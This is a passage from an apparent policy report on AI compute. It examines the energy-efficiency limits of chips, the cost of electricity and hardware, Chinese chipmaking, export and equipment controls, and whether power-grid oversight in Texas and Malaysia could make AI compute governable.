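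Rubin's power draw is also uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* relays an unofficial report that Nvidia raised it to 2,300 watts. That would lower Rubin's efficiency and increase the remaining room for improvement to about 310 times at 4 bits and 170 times at 16. Nvidia says a 100-megawatt data centre can hold 40,000 of these GPUs, which is 2,500 watts per GPU including processors, networking and cooling. If each GPU drew 2,300 watts, only 200 watts per GPU would remain for everything else, so they probably run below that in practice.

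Better use of existing chips could add to these gains. Clusters achieve only about 45% to 55% of their theoretical speed, according to *Photons = Tokens*, so even perfect software would only roughly double the useful work they do. Real software is unlikely to achieve that full gain.

### How long the gains would take

The two-year doubling is close to the measured trend. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that leading chips doubled in efficiency every two years, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gives roughly 40% a year in 2026. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) finds that the energy per 16-bit operation in Nvidia's data-centre chips fell 31% a year from 2016 to 2024, so efficiency doubled every 1.9 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues found a faster doubling, every 1.6 years, for the best chip of each year since 2007.

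Scientific supercomputers have improved more slowly. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) reports that the most efficient machine improved from 4.5 billion operations per joule in late 2013 to 65 billion in 2023, doubling about every two and a half years, with little improvement in the latest rankings.

At the 4-bit figure, efficiency would reach the central estimate of the limit around 2042 if it doubled every two years. If that estimate is off by a factor of five, the date moves by nearly five years in either direction. With a doubling every three years, the central date is 2050, with a range of about 2043 to 2057. Progress would probably slow well before then, since reaching the limit would require designers to get every factor close to its best possible value at once.

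Recent gains also depend on the number format. The B200 of 2024 used 0.44 joules per trillion 16-bit operations, and Rubin uses about 0.45, so peak efficiency at 16 bits has not improved in two years. At 8 bits, Rubin does about twice as many operations per joule as the B200, so developers who can use shorter numbers have kept to the trend.

Data movement is improving more slowly than arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the best chips' memory bandwidth per watt grew 19% a year, doubling every 3.9 years. Rubin's memory bandwidth is 19.2 terabytes a second in Nvidia's newer specifications. At 5 picojoules per bit, reading memory at that speed would take about 770 watts, over 40% of the chip's 1,800-watt power budget. An H100 would use 134 watts, or 19% of its budget. Both shares may be too high because newer memory probably uses less energy per bit, and chips rarely read at full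 speed when training. But if Rubin did read at full speed, eliminating the energy used by arithmetic, with no other improvements, would reduce its power only about 2.3-fold.

Manufacturers could still make chips cheaper after energy efficiency stopped improving, but the cost of electricity would then set a minimum price per operation.

### Transistors are shrinking slowly

Smaller transistors used to provide most of the gains in efficiency. Switching energy still falls with each generation because gate capacitance does, but the industry's roadmap projects little further shrinking. Ho and colleagues cite the 2022 edition of this document, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, which projects that the spacing between transistor gates will fall from 48 nanometres in the 3-nanometre generation to 38 by 2037. If every dimension shrank in proportion, density would rise by 60% in about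 fifteen years. At the old Moore's law rate of doubling every two years, it would rise about 180-fold over the same period. Manufacturers can also stack transistors on top of one another, which raises density without shrinking them.

The same roadmap expects no fall in wire capacitance per unit length and a supply voltage of about 0.6 volts. If wires shorten in proportion to gate spacing, as Ho and colleagues assume, the energy needed to charge each wire would fall only about 1.7-fold by 2037. Nearly all of a 200-fold gain would have to come from fewer switches per operation, much lower voltages, or smaller transistors than the roadmap expects.

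Manufacturers' figures for individual generations also show modest gains. TSMC advertises about 15% more transistors per unit of area for its 2-nanometre process than for its 3-nanometre process, and 25% to 30% less power at the same speed. The two processes came about three years apart, so the power saving amounts to an efficiency gain of 10% to 13% a year, far below the 40% that accelerators have achieved. Most of the difference has come from chip design and shorter number formats. If only transistors kept improving, seven or eight doublings would take around half a century.

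On-chip memory has shrunk even less. The cell that stores one bit stayed almost the same size between TSMC's 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre processes, so designers who want more memory beside the arithmetic units have to give up space for it. Smaller transistors are not necessarily cheaper. If a wafer holds 15% more transistors but its price rises by more than 15%, each transistor costs more. Designers may then gain speed and save power without getting more transistors for their money.

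### Could other kinds of hardware go further?

Ho and colleagues' limit does not apply to hardware that works in a fundamentally different way. Working devices exist for four such alternatives, but none is close to replacing accelerators.

**Reversible computing** avoids erasing information, so Landauer's minimum does not apply to it. In practice, designers try to charge wires gradually and then recover energy that would otherwise be lost as heat. Reversible logic saves nothing unless the circuit also recovers energy. Cutting the losses tenfold means running each circuit about ten times slower, so doing the same work in the same time takes about ten times as many chips. By Ho and colleagues' figures, an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, and its electricity for five years about $3,000. The extra chips would therefore have cost far more than the electricity they saved. The trade could make sense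 only if chips became very cheap compared with power.

**Analogue computing** stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell. A voltage across the cell produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and currents on a shared wire add up, so the chip multiplies and adds without moving the weights. In 2023 IBM researchers reported an analogue chip that reached 12.4 trillion operations per joule on speech recognition. That is slightly better than Rubin's peak at 8 bits, even though IBM used a much older manufacturing process. But analogue operations are noisier than digital ones, and the speech model was tiny by current standards.

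**Optical computing** uses light to multiply numbers, which avoids charging wires but requires converting data between light and electricity. In the most complete demonstration, in 2025, a processor from the company Lightmatter ran several small standard AI models at nearly the accuracy of electronic chips. It performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on about 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion per joule, a little over a third of Rubin's figure at 16 bits. Optics already has a clearer advantage in carrying data between chips.

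**Superconducting circuits** have no electrical resistance but need cooling to about 4 kelvin. Researchers at Yokohama National University built a 4-bit microprocessor in which each switch used about 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Removing a joule of heat at that temperature takes very roughly 1,000 joules of electricity, so the total is about 1.4 attojoules per switch, over thirty times less than the H100's average of 48 attojoules. This is the most impressive of these results on energy, but it is also the furthest from a useful AI chip, because the processor had only about 20,000 switching elements and the H100 has 80 billion transistors.

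These results make it plausible that computing could eventually pass the conventional limit, but none comes from a working system that is cheaper overall than a digital accelerator. A replacement would also have to match decades of investment in CMOS factories and software. Such a replacement is possible within twenty years, since computing has changed its underlying technology before, but it is a poor basis for a forecast.

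### The brain as a comparison

The human brain runs on about 20 watts (*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, 2026), yet it does many things better than computers that use far more power. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates that the brain performs roughly 30 to 3,000 times (1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude) more operations per joule than current AI hardware. The range is wide because researchers know little about which events in the brain count as operations.

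Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy is the most thorough attempt to count the brain's operations. Estimates based on the brain's mechanisms mostly fell between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. Dividing by the brain's 20 watts gives 5 × 10¹¹ to 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. At the bottom of that range, Rubin's 16-bit arithmetic is already about four times as efficient as the brain. At the top, the brain is over 2,000 times as efficient as Rubin and about level with Ho and colleagues' central limit for 4-bit arithmetic. The brain is therefore only weak evidence that computers could go far beyond that limit. It does show that a physical system can do a lot with slow, noisy parts that keep memory and computation in the same place, as analogue chips try to do.

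## Would slower chip progress keep compute scarce and governable?

Progress in chips weakens compute controls, so a slowdown ought to strengthen them. Conventional chips may have only seven or eight doublings of energy efficiency left, and prices could level off before those doublings run out. Whether a slowdown would keep large amounts of compute with a few owners who are easy to monitor depends more on who can make the chips than on the chips themselves.

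### The case for scarcity

Renting the compute for a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $220 million today. If price-performance grew by only 5% a year, roughly the rate at which bandwidth per dollar has risen on Nvidia's data-centre cards with GDDR memory, that cost would take 110 years to fall to $1 million, compared with 21 years at 30% growth.

On Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, the same run would take about 10,700 chips for 90 days, at the 30% of peak speed assumed earlier. The GPUs alone would cost about $590 million and draw 19 megawatts. Without faster chips to shrink that cluster until it fits into an ordinary office, a developer in the 2040s would still need a building with permits and a large grid connection, which outsiders can notice. If only a few companies can make suitable chips, a rule that binds those companies reaches every buyer.

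Better algorithms weaken the case that slower chip progress would keep compute governable. If the operations needed for a given capability fall threefold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would cost $1 million in 4.0 years with hardware price-performance improving 30% a year, and in 4.9 years with no hardware improvement. Halting chip progress would therefore add only about eleven months. Scarce chips can still restrict who trains the largest models or runs millions of copies of one. Slower chip progress might also slow algorithmic progress, since researchers need compute to test new methods, although AI companies could keep buying more chips of the same quality.

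### Factories that few can afford

The writer Gwern Branwen made an early version of the supply argument in *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay written largely in 2012. Its main concern was whole-brain emulation, the simulation of a human brain in software, which would need enormous computing power. Branwen argued that a government or coalition could delay emulation by regulating chip factories, because the industry depends on so few of them.

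By Branwen's figures, a leading factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010, and one for TSMC's planned "1-nanometre" generation will cost over $32 billion in 2028, a doubling roughly every seven years. Under "Moore's second law", which Branwen cites, the cost doubles every three or four years, and even at four years a factory would cost about $270 billion in 2028. Forecasts from the 2010s were closer. The Economist's *Double, double, toil and trouble* reported an industry estimate of $7 billion for a leading factory at the time and over $16 billion for one making 5-nanometre chips.

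Even this slower rise drove most manufacturers out. According to a count in Branwen's essay, 20 companies made chips at 130 nanometres, an old generation, and five did at 20 to 22. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), TSMC dominated production below 7 nanometres by 2023, and Samsung and Intel were the only other producers. Advanced factories also depend on ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip.

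Branwen argues that regulation would slow chip progress even if it scattered production among smaller or hidden factories. Chips get cheaper and better with volume, so small factories would make worse chips at higher prices. A secret factory would also need clean rooms and tens of megawatts of power. The essay compares chips with nuclear weapons, which have spread to far fewer countries than people expected in 1945. Newcomers have mostly built crude ones. Branwen concludes that the most advanced version of a technology is the easiest to suppress. For AI, that helps only as long as older chips are much worse than new ones.

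The essay also described China as the plan's main weakness. A Chinese processor designer had projected parity with Intel by about 2031, and Branwen thought China very unlikely to join an agreement to slow chip progress.

### Why scarcity may not last

A slowdown helps whoever is behind. If the best chips improve by a fraction g each year, a producer n years behind makes chips that are slower by a factor of

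(1 + g)ⁿ

The 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-centre GPUs grew 62% a year between 2007 and 2025. At that rate, a producer four years behind has chips about a seventh as fast as the best. If growth slowed to 10% a year, the same lag would leave its chips about two-thirds as fast, and a buyer could make up the difference by using about 50% more of them.

The lag between followers and the frontier can change, but if followers lack a machine they cannot buy or build, a slowdown at the frontier only leaves the lag where it is. Slower progress also keeps chips worth using for longer, so the number in use grows, including chips that smugglers or second-hand dealers have moved out of regulators' sight.

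Prices can also fall without better transistors. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e offered about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300 at the end of 2025. But the data count only Google's own costs for the TPU, and Nvidia's full selling price for the GB300. If the GB300 carries Nvidia's overall gross margin of about 75%, its performance per dollar would be four times as high when measured at cost, which is better than the TPU's. By this rough estimate, Nvidia's margin explains the whole gap.

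If competition cut the margin from 75% to 50%, the price would halve, which equals 2.6 years of price-performance progress at 30% a year. Removing the margin completely would equal 5.3 years. Either gain can happen only once, but it would come just when slower chip progress was supposed to keep compute scarce. Buyers pay a premium for a chip that rivals cannot match yet, and a chip that has stopped improving is easier to match.

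Competition has barely started to have this effect. AMD and Intel have narrowed Nvidia's lead, but not by enough to shift the market, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. Google and its partner Broadcom have recently begun selling TPUs to outside customers, though these sales do not yet appear in Epoch AI's data.

Mature hardware industries also give some support to the view that slower progress would keep compute scarce, since slow progress can leave a market with fewer suppliers and weaker competition. Branwen recounts how scores of hard-drive makers merged into three. After floods in Thailand stopped much of their production in 2011, one large buyer's cost per gigabyte took two years to return to its old level, and then fell more slowly than before.

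### How far Chinese chipmakers have come

Memory chips offer a partial test of whether followers catch up when a technology slows. Gains in the capacity of DRAM, the memory in ordinary computers, have slowed sharply. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, was fourth in the world by the second quarter of 2026, with 9.5% of revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. It reached that position without EUV lithography machines. YMTC, which makes the flash memory used in solid-state drives, raised its share of world revenue from 9% to 14% in a year. Samsung has licensed some of YMTC's patents. A severe shortage helped both Chinese companies, and it explains CXMT's gross margin of about 85% in the first half of 2026 as much as the company's skill does.

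China's total chip output also grew, from 109 billion chips in 2015 to 484 billion in 2025 (Wang 2026, *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade*). These totals count a simple controller the same as an AI accelerator, so they are weak evidence about accelerators.

Accelerators are still improving fast, and there China remains far behind. Epoch AI compares Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, with Nvidia in 2026:

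| | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 4 times |
| Their combined power, in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million | 26 times |
| Flagship's 4-bit speed, trillion operations a second | 2,000 | 13,500 | 7 times |
| 4-bit speed per dollar, billion operations a second | 100 | 340 | 3.4 times |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar, GB/s | 0.2 | 0.2 | none |

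The last two rows assume a price of $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT, because no reliable price exists. Under that assumption, Chinese hardware may be least disadvantaged at generating text, which depends on memory bandwidth. Nvidia's better software probably widens every gap in practice.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main bottleneck for Huawei's chip production. Epoch AI estimates that about half of Huawei's 2026 chips use ordinary memory, a third use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and only 240,000 use Chinese HBM. That last figure may be too high. Tom's Hardware reports that no Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume, and that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's newest HBM works, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output might stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

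Processors seem to be less of a limit on volume. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively put the advanced capacity of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and projected 80,000 in 2027. But SMIC lags in quality. Its best process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin.

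The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* similarly found that China had made progress but still faced critical constraints in processors, memory, chip-making equipment and software, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*. Chinese state media have been more optimistic. An industry analyst in Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* claimed that the gap with the frontier was "no longer wide", but SMIC's transistor density does not support that claim.

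Chinese chipmakers have gained ground in their home market faster than in technology. Nvidia's share of the Chinese data-centre AI chip market fell to 34% in the first half of 2026, according to industry figures in Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*. Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators there and Huawei 572,000. Nvidia lost share partly because export controls limited its supply.

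US licensing decisions could still affect China's computing power more than anything Chinese factories do this decade. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Those chips would have about 3.4 times the total processing performance (TPP) of Huawei's entire 2026 output. China also has illegal ways to get chips. *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial* (2026) reports that a US House committee alleges smuggling networks and large-scale fraud.

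Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. That forecast is weak evidence about the 2040s, and bottlenecks can ease quickly. For example, Epoch expects the gap in usable high-bandwidth memory between the two companies to narrow from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028.

### Controls on chip-making equipment

Export limits on chips become less effective as chips get cheaper. Chip prices matter much less for limits on chipmaking equipment, because buying a million cheap chips doesn't bring a country closer to making its own. Equipment limits also apply to a few large, expensive machines that need regular service, instead of millions of small chips. Ansari writes that the technology for monitoring the construction of new factories already exists, and rates equipment restrictions as deployable today.

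The controls have had a measurable effect. Without EUV, SMIC has to expose each fine layer several times with older deep ultraviolet machines, which lowers output and raises costs. Epoch AI expects this to keep SMIC at roughly the 5-nanometre level until at least the end of the decade. Huawei cut the size of its processor dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres for its 2026 chips, probably because larger dies made by SMIC would have had too many defects.

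Equipment controls don't stop anyone from buying finished chips. They matter because they keep states dependent on foreign suppliers, which makes rules on chip sales effective. Over decades, several developments could end that dependence.

China could build its own lithography machines. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment told Global Times that the "dry" lithography tools it has sold have processed more than ten million wafers. These tools are two steps behind EUV, and Epoch AI does not expect advanced Chinese lithography before 2030. ASML spent many years developing EUV, but a follower knows that the machine works, and it would be hard to stop a determined state from copying it over thirty years.

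Designers could also work around the missing machines by stacking layers of processor circuits, which would fit more transistors into a given area without finer printing. Huawei plans to do this, and its first AI chip of this kind is due in 2030. Nvidia is expected to stack its own, denser circuits in 2028, so stacking would not close the gap while both companies keep advancing. It could close much of the gap if TSMC's printing stopped improving.

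The controls themselves encourage this work. A study covered in Hale (2026), *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, found that US restrictions had helped China strengthen weak points in its supply chain. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict controls speed up a rival's own development and very loose ones let smuggling continue. The model does not identify the best level. The supply chain China builds in response may be far more expensive than the one it lost.

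China can also retaliate. It supplies more than 5% of the equipment and materials that US chipmakers use and has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors (Ruberry 2026, *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*). A government that fears losing these supplies may relax its controls long before China has its own EUV machine.

### Three scenarios

The table follows the 10²⁶-operation run to 2046. It assumes that GPU speed and price-performance improve at the same rate, and that competition among many suppliers cuts prices by a factor of 2.5, the gap between Google's and Nvidia's chips.

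| | Fast progress | Slow progress, concentrated supply | Slow progress, many suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in price-performance | 30% a year | 5% a year | 5% a year, plus one price cut |
| Cost of the run | $1.2 million | $83 million | $33 million |
| GPUs for a 90-day run | about 60 | about 4,000 | about 4,000 |
| Visibility | less than one of today's 72-GPU racks | a data centre of about 7 megawatts | the same data centre, but no supplier's records need show it |
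| Dependence on few suppliers | strong only at the frontier | strong for everyone | weak for anyone with a willing seller |

With fast progress, a fixed limit of 10²⁶ operations is useless by 2046, and only a limit that rises with the frontier remains effective. Both slow scenarios keep a training run of that size too expensive for individuals and most criminal groups. The number of suppliers matters little to them, since $33 million is nearly as prohibitive as $83 million.

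A state can afford either price, but the two slow scenarios are completely different for it, because the controls work on a state only while every capable supplier belongs to a country that enforces them. The third scenario does not require many suppliers, since a buyer that the others refuse needs only one independent source. Three companies still dominate DRAM after decades of consolidation, but the fourth-largest is now Chinese.

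Chip supply looks likely to stay concentrated into the 2030s. A long slowdown after that would make the concentration less secure, because Chinese manufacturers would be trying to catch up with leading chips that were barely improving. The slowdown could therefore make compute controls fail sooner against China, even if it made them last longer against individuals.

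## Will electricity become the main cost of AI compute, and could it be controlled?

In 2026 electricity was less than a tenth of the full cost of running a new accelerator, and its share has been falling, so cheaper chips will not necessarily make electricity the main cost. Governments could still limit compute by limiting power, since chips need power no matter who makes them. Getting a large grid connection is a bigger obstacle than paying for the power, and governments have shown that they can refuse one. But the amounts of compute in current US rules need so little power that a utility would hardly notice them.

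### The cost of an accelerator-hour

The simplest estimate spreads the purchase price over the chip's working life and adds the power bill:

cost per hour = K ÷ H + P × e

K is the chip's purchase price, including its share of the server and network. H is the chip's useful life in hours, P is its average power draw in kilowatts, including cooling, and e is the price of a kilowatt-hour.

SemiAnalysis estimates that a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, costs a large cloud company $3.9 million with networking and storage. That is about $54,000 per GPU, or $1.24 an hour if each GPU works for five years (43,800 hours).

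Nvidia rates the GPU at 1,200 watts. Epoch AI estimates that the processors and links in the server add 53% to this, switches and management computers add another 14%, and cooling and electrical losses add 40% more at full load. Together these multiply the GPU's power by 2.44 (1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4), so each GPU needs about 2.9 kilowatts of peak capacity. The average over a year is lower. In its model of a data centre's annual costs, Epoch AI assumes that cooling and losses add only 14% and that the equipment draws 71% of its full power, which makes P about 1.7 kilowatts.

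American industrial customers paid an average of 9.2 cents per kilowatt-hour in June 2026, according to government figures in *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?*, a guide by the venture capital firm Wing. At that price the GPU uses 16 cents' worth of electricity an hour, which is 11% of the total hourly cost of $1.39.

This estimate leaves out the building, interest and maintenance. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) gives the full cost to an owner. The table shows these figures alongside the electricity each GPU would use under the assumptions above.

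| GPU | Rated power | Full cost per hour | Electricity per hour | Electricity's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 1,200 W | $1.84 | $0.16 | 8.5% |
| Vera Rubin | 1,800 W | $3.57 | $0.23 | 6.5% |

Epoch AI's model produces a similar result. A one-gigawatt site costs its owner about $8.5 billion a year, and the model's assumptions imply that energy accounts for roughly $590 million of that, or 7%. If the computing equipment lasted only three years, the annual cost would be about $13 billion and electricity's share would be under 5%. If it lasted seven years, the cost would be $7 billion and the share about 8%.

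### What it would take for electricity to cost more

In the simple formula, hardware costs about eight times as much per hour as electricity. The table shows how much one input would have to change, with the others fixed, to make the two costs equal.

| Input | 2026 value | Value at which the costs are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Useful life | 5 years | 40 years |
| Purchase price per GPU | $54,000 | $6,800 |
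| Electricity price | 9.2 cents | 73 cents |

None of these is likely on its own. Few owners would want to run a chip for nearly 40 years. If Nvidia gave up its entire gross margin of about 75%, its part of the bill would fall fourfold, which is only half of the way there. Electricity at 73 cents would cost more than twice California's July 2026 average of 30.71 cents, which was the highest in the contiguous United States according to El Cronista's *Electricity prices rose in 44 states and DC* (2026).

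Smaller changes could add up, though. A GPU that cost half as much, lasted ten years and ran on electricity at 18.4 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost about as much to power as to buy.

People who think electricity must eventually dominate point out that arithmetic gets cheaper every year while a kilowatt-hour does not. They overlook the fact that each operation also needs less electricity every year. If chips and prices follow steady trends, the ratio of electricity cost to hardware cost changes each year by a factor of

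(1 + growth in performance per dollar) × (1 + growth in electricity price) ÷ (1 + growth in performance per watt)

The 41% annual growth that Del Sozzo and colleagues found in 16-bit performance per dollar is slower than the growth in performance per watt, about 55%. At a constant electricity price, the cost of electricity relative to hardware therefore falls about 9% a year (1.41/1.55 ≈ 0.91). Rated power rose only 4.6% a year, far more slowly than launch prices, so each watt of GPU became more expensive to buy. The electricity price would have had to rise almost 10% a year to keep the ratio of electricity to hardware costs constant. American industrial electricity prices rose 4.7% in the year to July 2026, which is fast by past standards but only about half that rate.

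Rubin fits this pattern. Its full cost per hour is 94% higher than the GB200's, but its rated power is only 50% higher, so electricity is a smaller share of the cost. If the unofficial report that Nvidia has raised Rubin's power to 2,300 watts is right, however, that share has stayed level.

This trend may not last, because GPU prices cannot rise 15% a year forever. Electricity could become the main cost if chips stopped improving, the number of suppliers grew and owners kept their hardware much longer. For example, if hardware prices fell fourfold and chips lasted ten years, hardware and electricity costs would be equal at today's electricity price. Among the previous section's scenarios, this could plausibly happen only in the third, which has slow progress and many suppliers.

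Even then, electricity would not keep a fixed amount of compute expensive for long unless efficiency also stopped improving. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 23 million GPU-hours on Rubin, if the chips reach 30% of their peak 16-bit speed. The total cost to an owner would be about $83 million, including about $5.4 million for electricity. Even with free chips, most individuals could not afford the electricity. At the recent 40% annual gain in energy efficiency, however, the electricity cost would fall to $1 million in five years and below $100,000 in twelve. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the efficiency limit for conventional chips implies a minimum electricity cost of about $40,000.

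### Why power is hard to get

The largest AI data centres now use as much electricity as cities. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first in November, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment. Colossus 2 had about 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, about 824. San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft plans to expand its Fairwater site in Wisconsin to about 2,263 megawatts by 2028.

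Electricity supply is a local problem rather than a global one, because developers build where there is already good infrastructure. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected about 945 terawatt-hours for 2030, just under 3%. Columbia Business School (2026), which draws on the agency's data, warns of grid congestion around gigawatt-scale clusters.

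Grids also expand much more slowly than data centres. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. The International Energy Agency found that a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies, and that waiting times for transformers and cables had doubled in three years. It thought about a fifth of planned data-centre projects were at risk of delay.

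Queues for grid connections look even worse, but they overstate future demand. The queue for the main Texas grid held more than 1,800 projects in August 2026, with a potential demand of over 474 gigawatts, while the grid's record peak is a little over 90. When the operator sorted the requests in September, it conditionally placed only 204 projects, with 66.4 gigawatts, in its top tier and excluded 373 projects, with 302.2 gigawatts, from the first round. Developers often file requests for sites they may never build, and the chair of the state's utility commission predicted that much of the load would never arrive.

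Many developers avoid the wait by generating their own power. *Despite Hype, the Top 10 Data Center States Averaged 14.46¢ Per Kwh*, from the Institute for Energy Research, an American advocacy group, cites a count by the data firm Cleanview of at least 46 data centres, with a combined 56 gigawatts, that do this. Large gas turbines also have long delivery times, so some buyers have turned to unusual equipment. Crusoe, which is building the Abilene site, has a $1.25 billion agreement for 29 turbines derived from jet engines. Meta plans to power a data centre in El Paso with more than 800 small mobile generators.

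Such purchases make sense because power is a small part of a site's total cost. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt site costs about $44 billion to build and equip. On its annual cost model, doubling the price of electricity would raise the site's yearly cost by only about 7%, and a year without power would cost the developer far more. A tax on data centres' electricity would therefore do little to restrict compute. Refusing to connect a site to the grid can delay it by years, unless the developer can generate enough of its own power.

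### Texas stops connections

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott told the Texas utility commission and ERCOT, which runs the state's main grid, to audit every data-centre project in the connection process. ERCOT paused Batch Zero, its first joint study of large power users, the same day and stopped approving the start-up of data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. As of 28 November it had given no public sign of lifting the pause. A separate halt on environmental permits for data centres lasted from 21 September to mid-November.

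Governor Abbott issued the order to protect the grid and find out which projects were real. The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) describes it as a response to unprecedented growth in demand, about 90% of it from data centres. Patel (2026), in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*, reports that projects could lose access to the grid if they do not disclose their ownership, finances, water use and effects on local communities. The order was not about AI capabilities or who rents the chips.

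It still shows how quickly an electricity regulator can act. One letter from a governor halted approvals for a whole class of large sites within a day, whereas a chip export rule takes months to write. Texas also had a legal basis in Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025 and requires loads of 75 megawatts or more to disclose information and to cut their use when the grid is short of power (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). The commission's staff have since proposed a standard contract that would let ERCOT and the commission audit large customers. Adding questions about chips and tenants to such a contract would be a small change.

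These powers also had important gaps. KERA News' *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026) reports that the pause exempted data centres that generate their own power, those outside ERCOT's territory and those under construction with an approved connection. ERCOT planned to verify the details of 250 to 300 large consumers and to ask medium-sized ones, with requests between 25 and 75 megawatts, about their effects on local communities. It had counted 157 medium-sized consumers in April. Smaller data centres did not have to answer any questions.

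Power controls also work only on a government's own territory, or on that of a country willing to cooperate. The US government can stop Nvidia from selling a chip to a company in Shenzhen, but only China can cut off that company's electricity.

### Malaysia tries to match power to chips

Malaysia is a test of that cooperation. In November 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, acknowledged that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs legally and then shipped them abroad to evade US export controls. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*, his ministry wants operators to disclose how many GPUs they import, how much power they use, where their facilities are and who their large customers are. The purpose is to keep chips imported for domestic use from leaving the country.

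The plan also has an energy purpose, as operators would have to pay for all the electricity capacity they reserve, even if they use only half. Malaysia had already begun to act against "phantom" demand in January, when it required data centres to use 85% of the maximum demand they declared, according to W.Media's *Malaysia tightens rules to prevent ‘phantom’ power demand by data centers* (2026). Under the plan, a company that reserves power for GPUs it has secretly re-exported would have to pay for capacity it doesn't use.

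A site's chip count cannot be determined from its electricity use alone. Assuming Epoch AI's overheads, a site that draws ten megawatts at peak could contain about 5,900 H100s with a combined TPP of 93 million, or about 2,300 Rubin GPUs with 320 million, more than three times the computing power. The uncertainty is larger in practice, because GPUs often draw less than their rated power and cooling varies between sites. Tom's Hardware concludes that reliable checks need physical inventories or some way to track individual processors.

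Power readings are more useful for detecting missing chips. Ten thousand H100s need about 17 megawatts at full load. If an operator declares that many and the site never draws more than two megawatts, most of them are idle or somewhere else. An inspector would then know which site to check. Low power use can have an innocent explanation, because GPUs can sit in boxes for months before anyone installs them, and a smuggler could hide missing chips by running cheap old servers to use up power.

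Malaysia is a long way from such checks. The disclosure duty would cover only GPUs under US export controls, and the digital ministry expects a data-centre bill to reach Parliament in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). An analyst told the paper that most operators had confidentiality agreements with their customers, and companies that only rent out space may not know who ultimately uses the computers. On 1 December Johari asked the United States for a list of importers. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he told Parliament, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

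The United States does not have complete information about its own data centres either. Most operators treat details of their energy use as business secrets. The Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, began voluntary pilot surveys in 2026, after identifying 196 companies with data centres in three areas. It plans a mandatory national survey.

### Which sites stand out

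Outsiders can already find the biggest sites without any disclosure law. Epoch AI uses satellite images, building permits, company announcements and news reports. When it doesn't know which chips a site has, it estimates the site's power from its cooling equipment. It says about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Data centres below about 100 megawatts are much harder to find. Epoch AI reports that the sites it tracks have about a quarter of the world's AI compute. Some of the rest must be in buildings that no outsider has identified.

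A utility can measure electricity use even at small sites, because it has a contract and a meter for each customer. But a constant five-megawatt load could come from a cryptocurrency mine, an ordinary data centre or a cluster of accelerators, and an AI site of around one megawatt has roughly the same demand as a hospital or a modest factory. To tell them apart, someone has to ask the customer or visit the site.

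The restricted amounts of compute are mostly at the small end of this range, and they need less power with each generation of chips. The next table multiplies the GPUs' rated power by 2.44 to account for the rest of the site's power use. Its last column assumes ten more years of 40% annual gains in efficiency, a 29-fold improvement that conventional chips could probably achieve.

| Compute | H100 | Rubin | Ten years after Rubin |
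|---|---|---|---|
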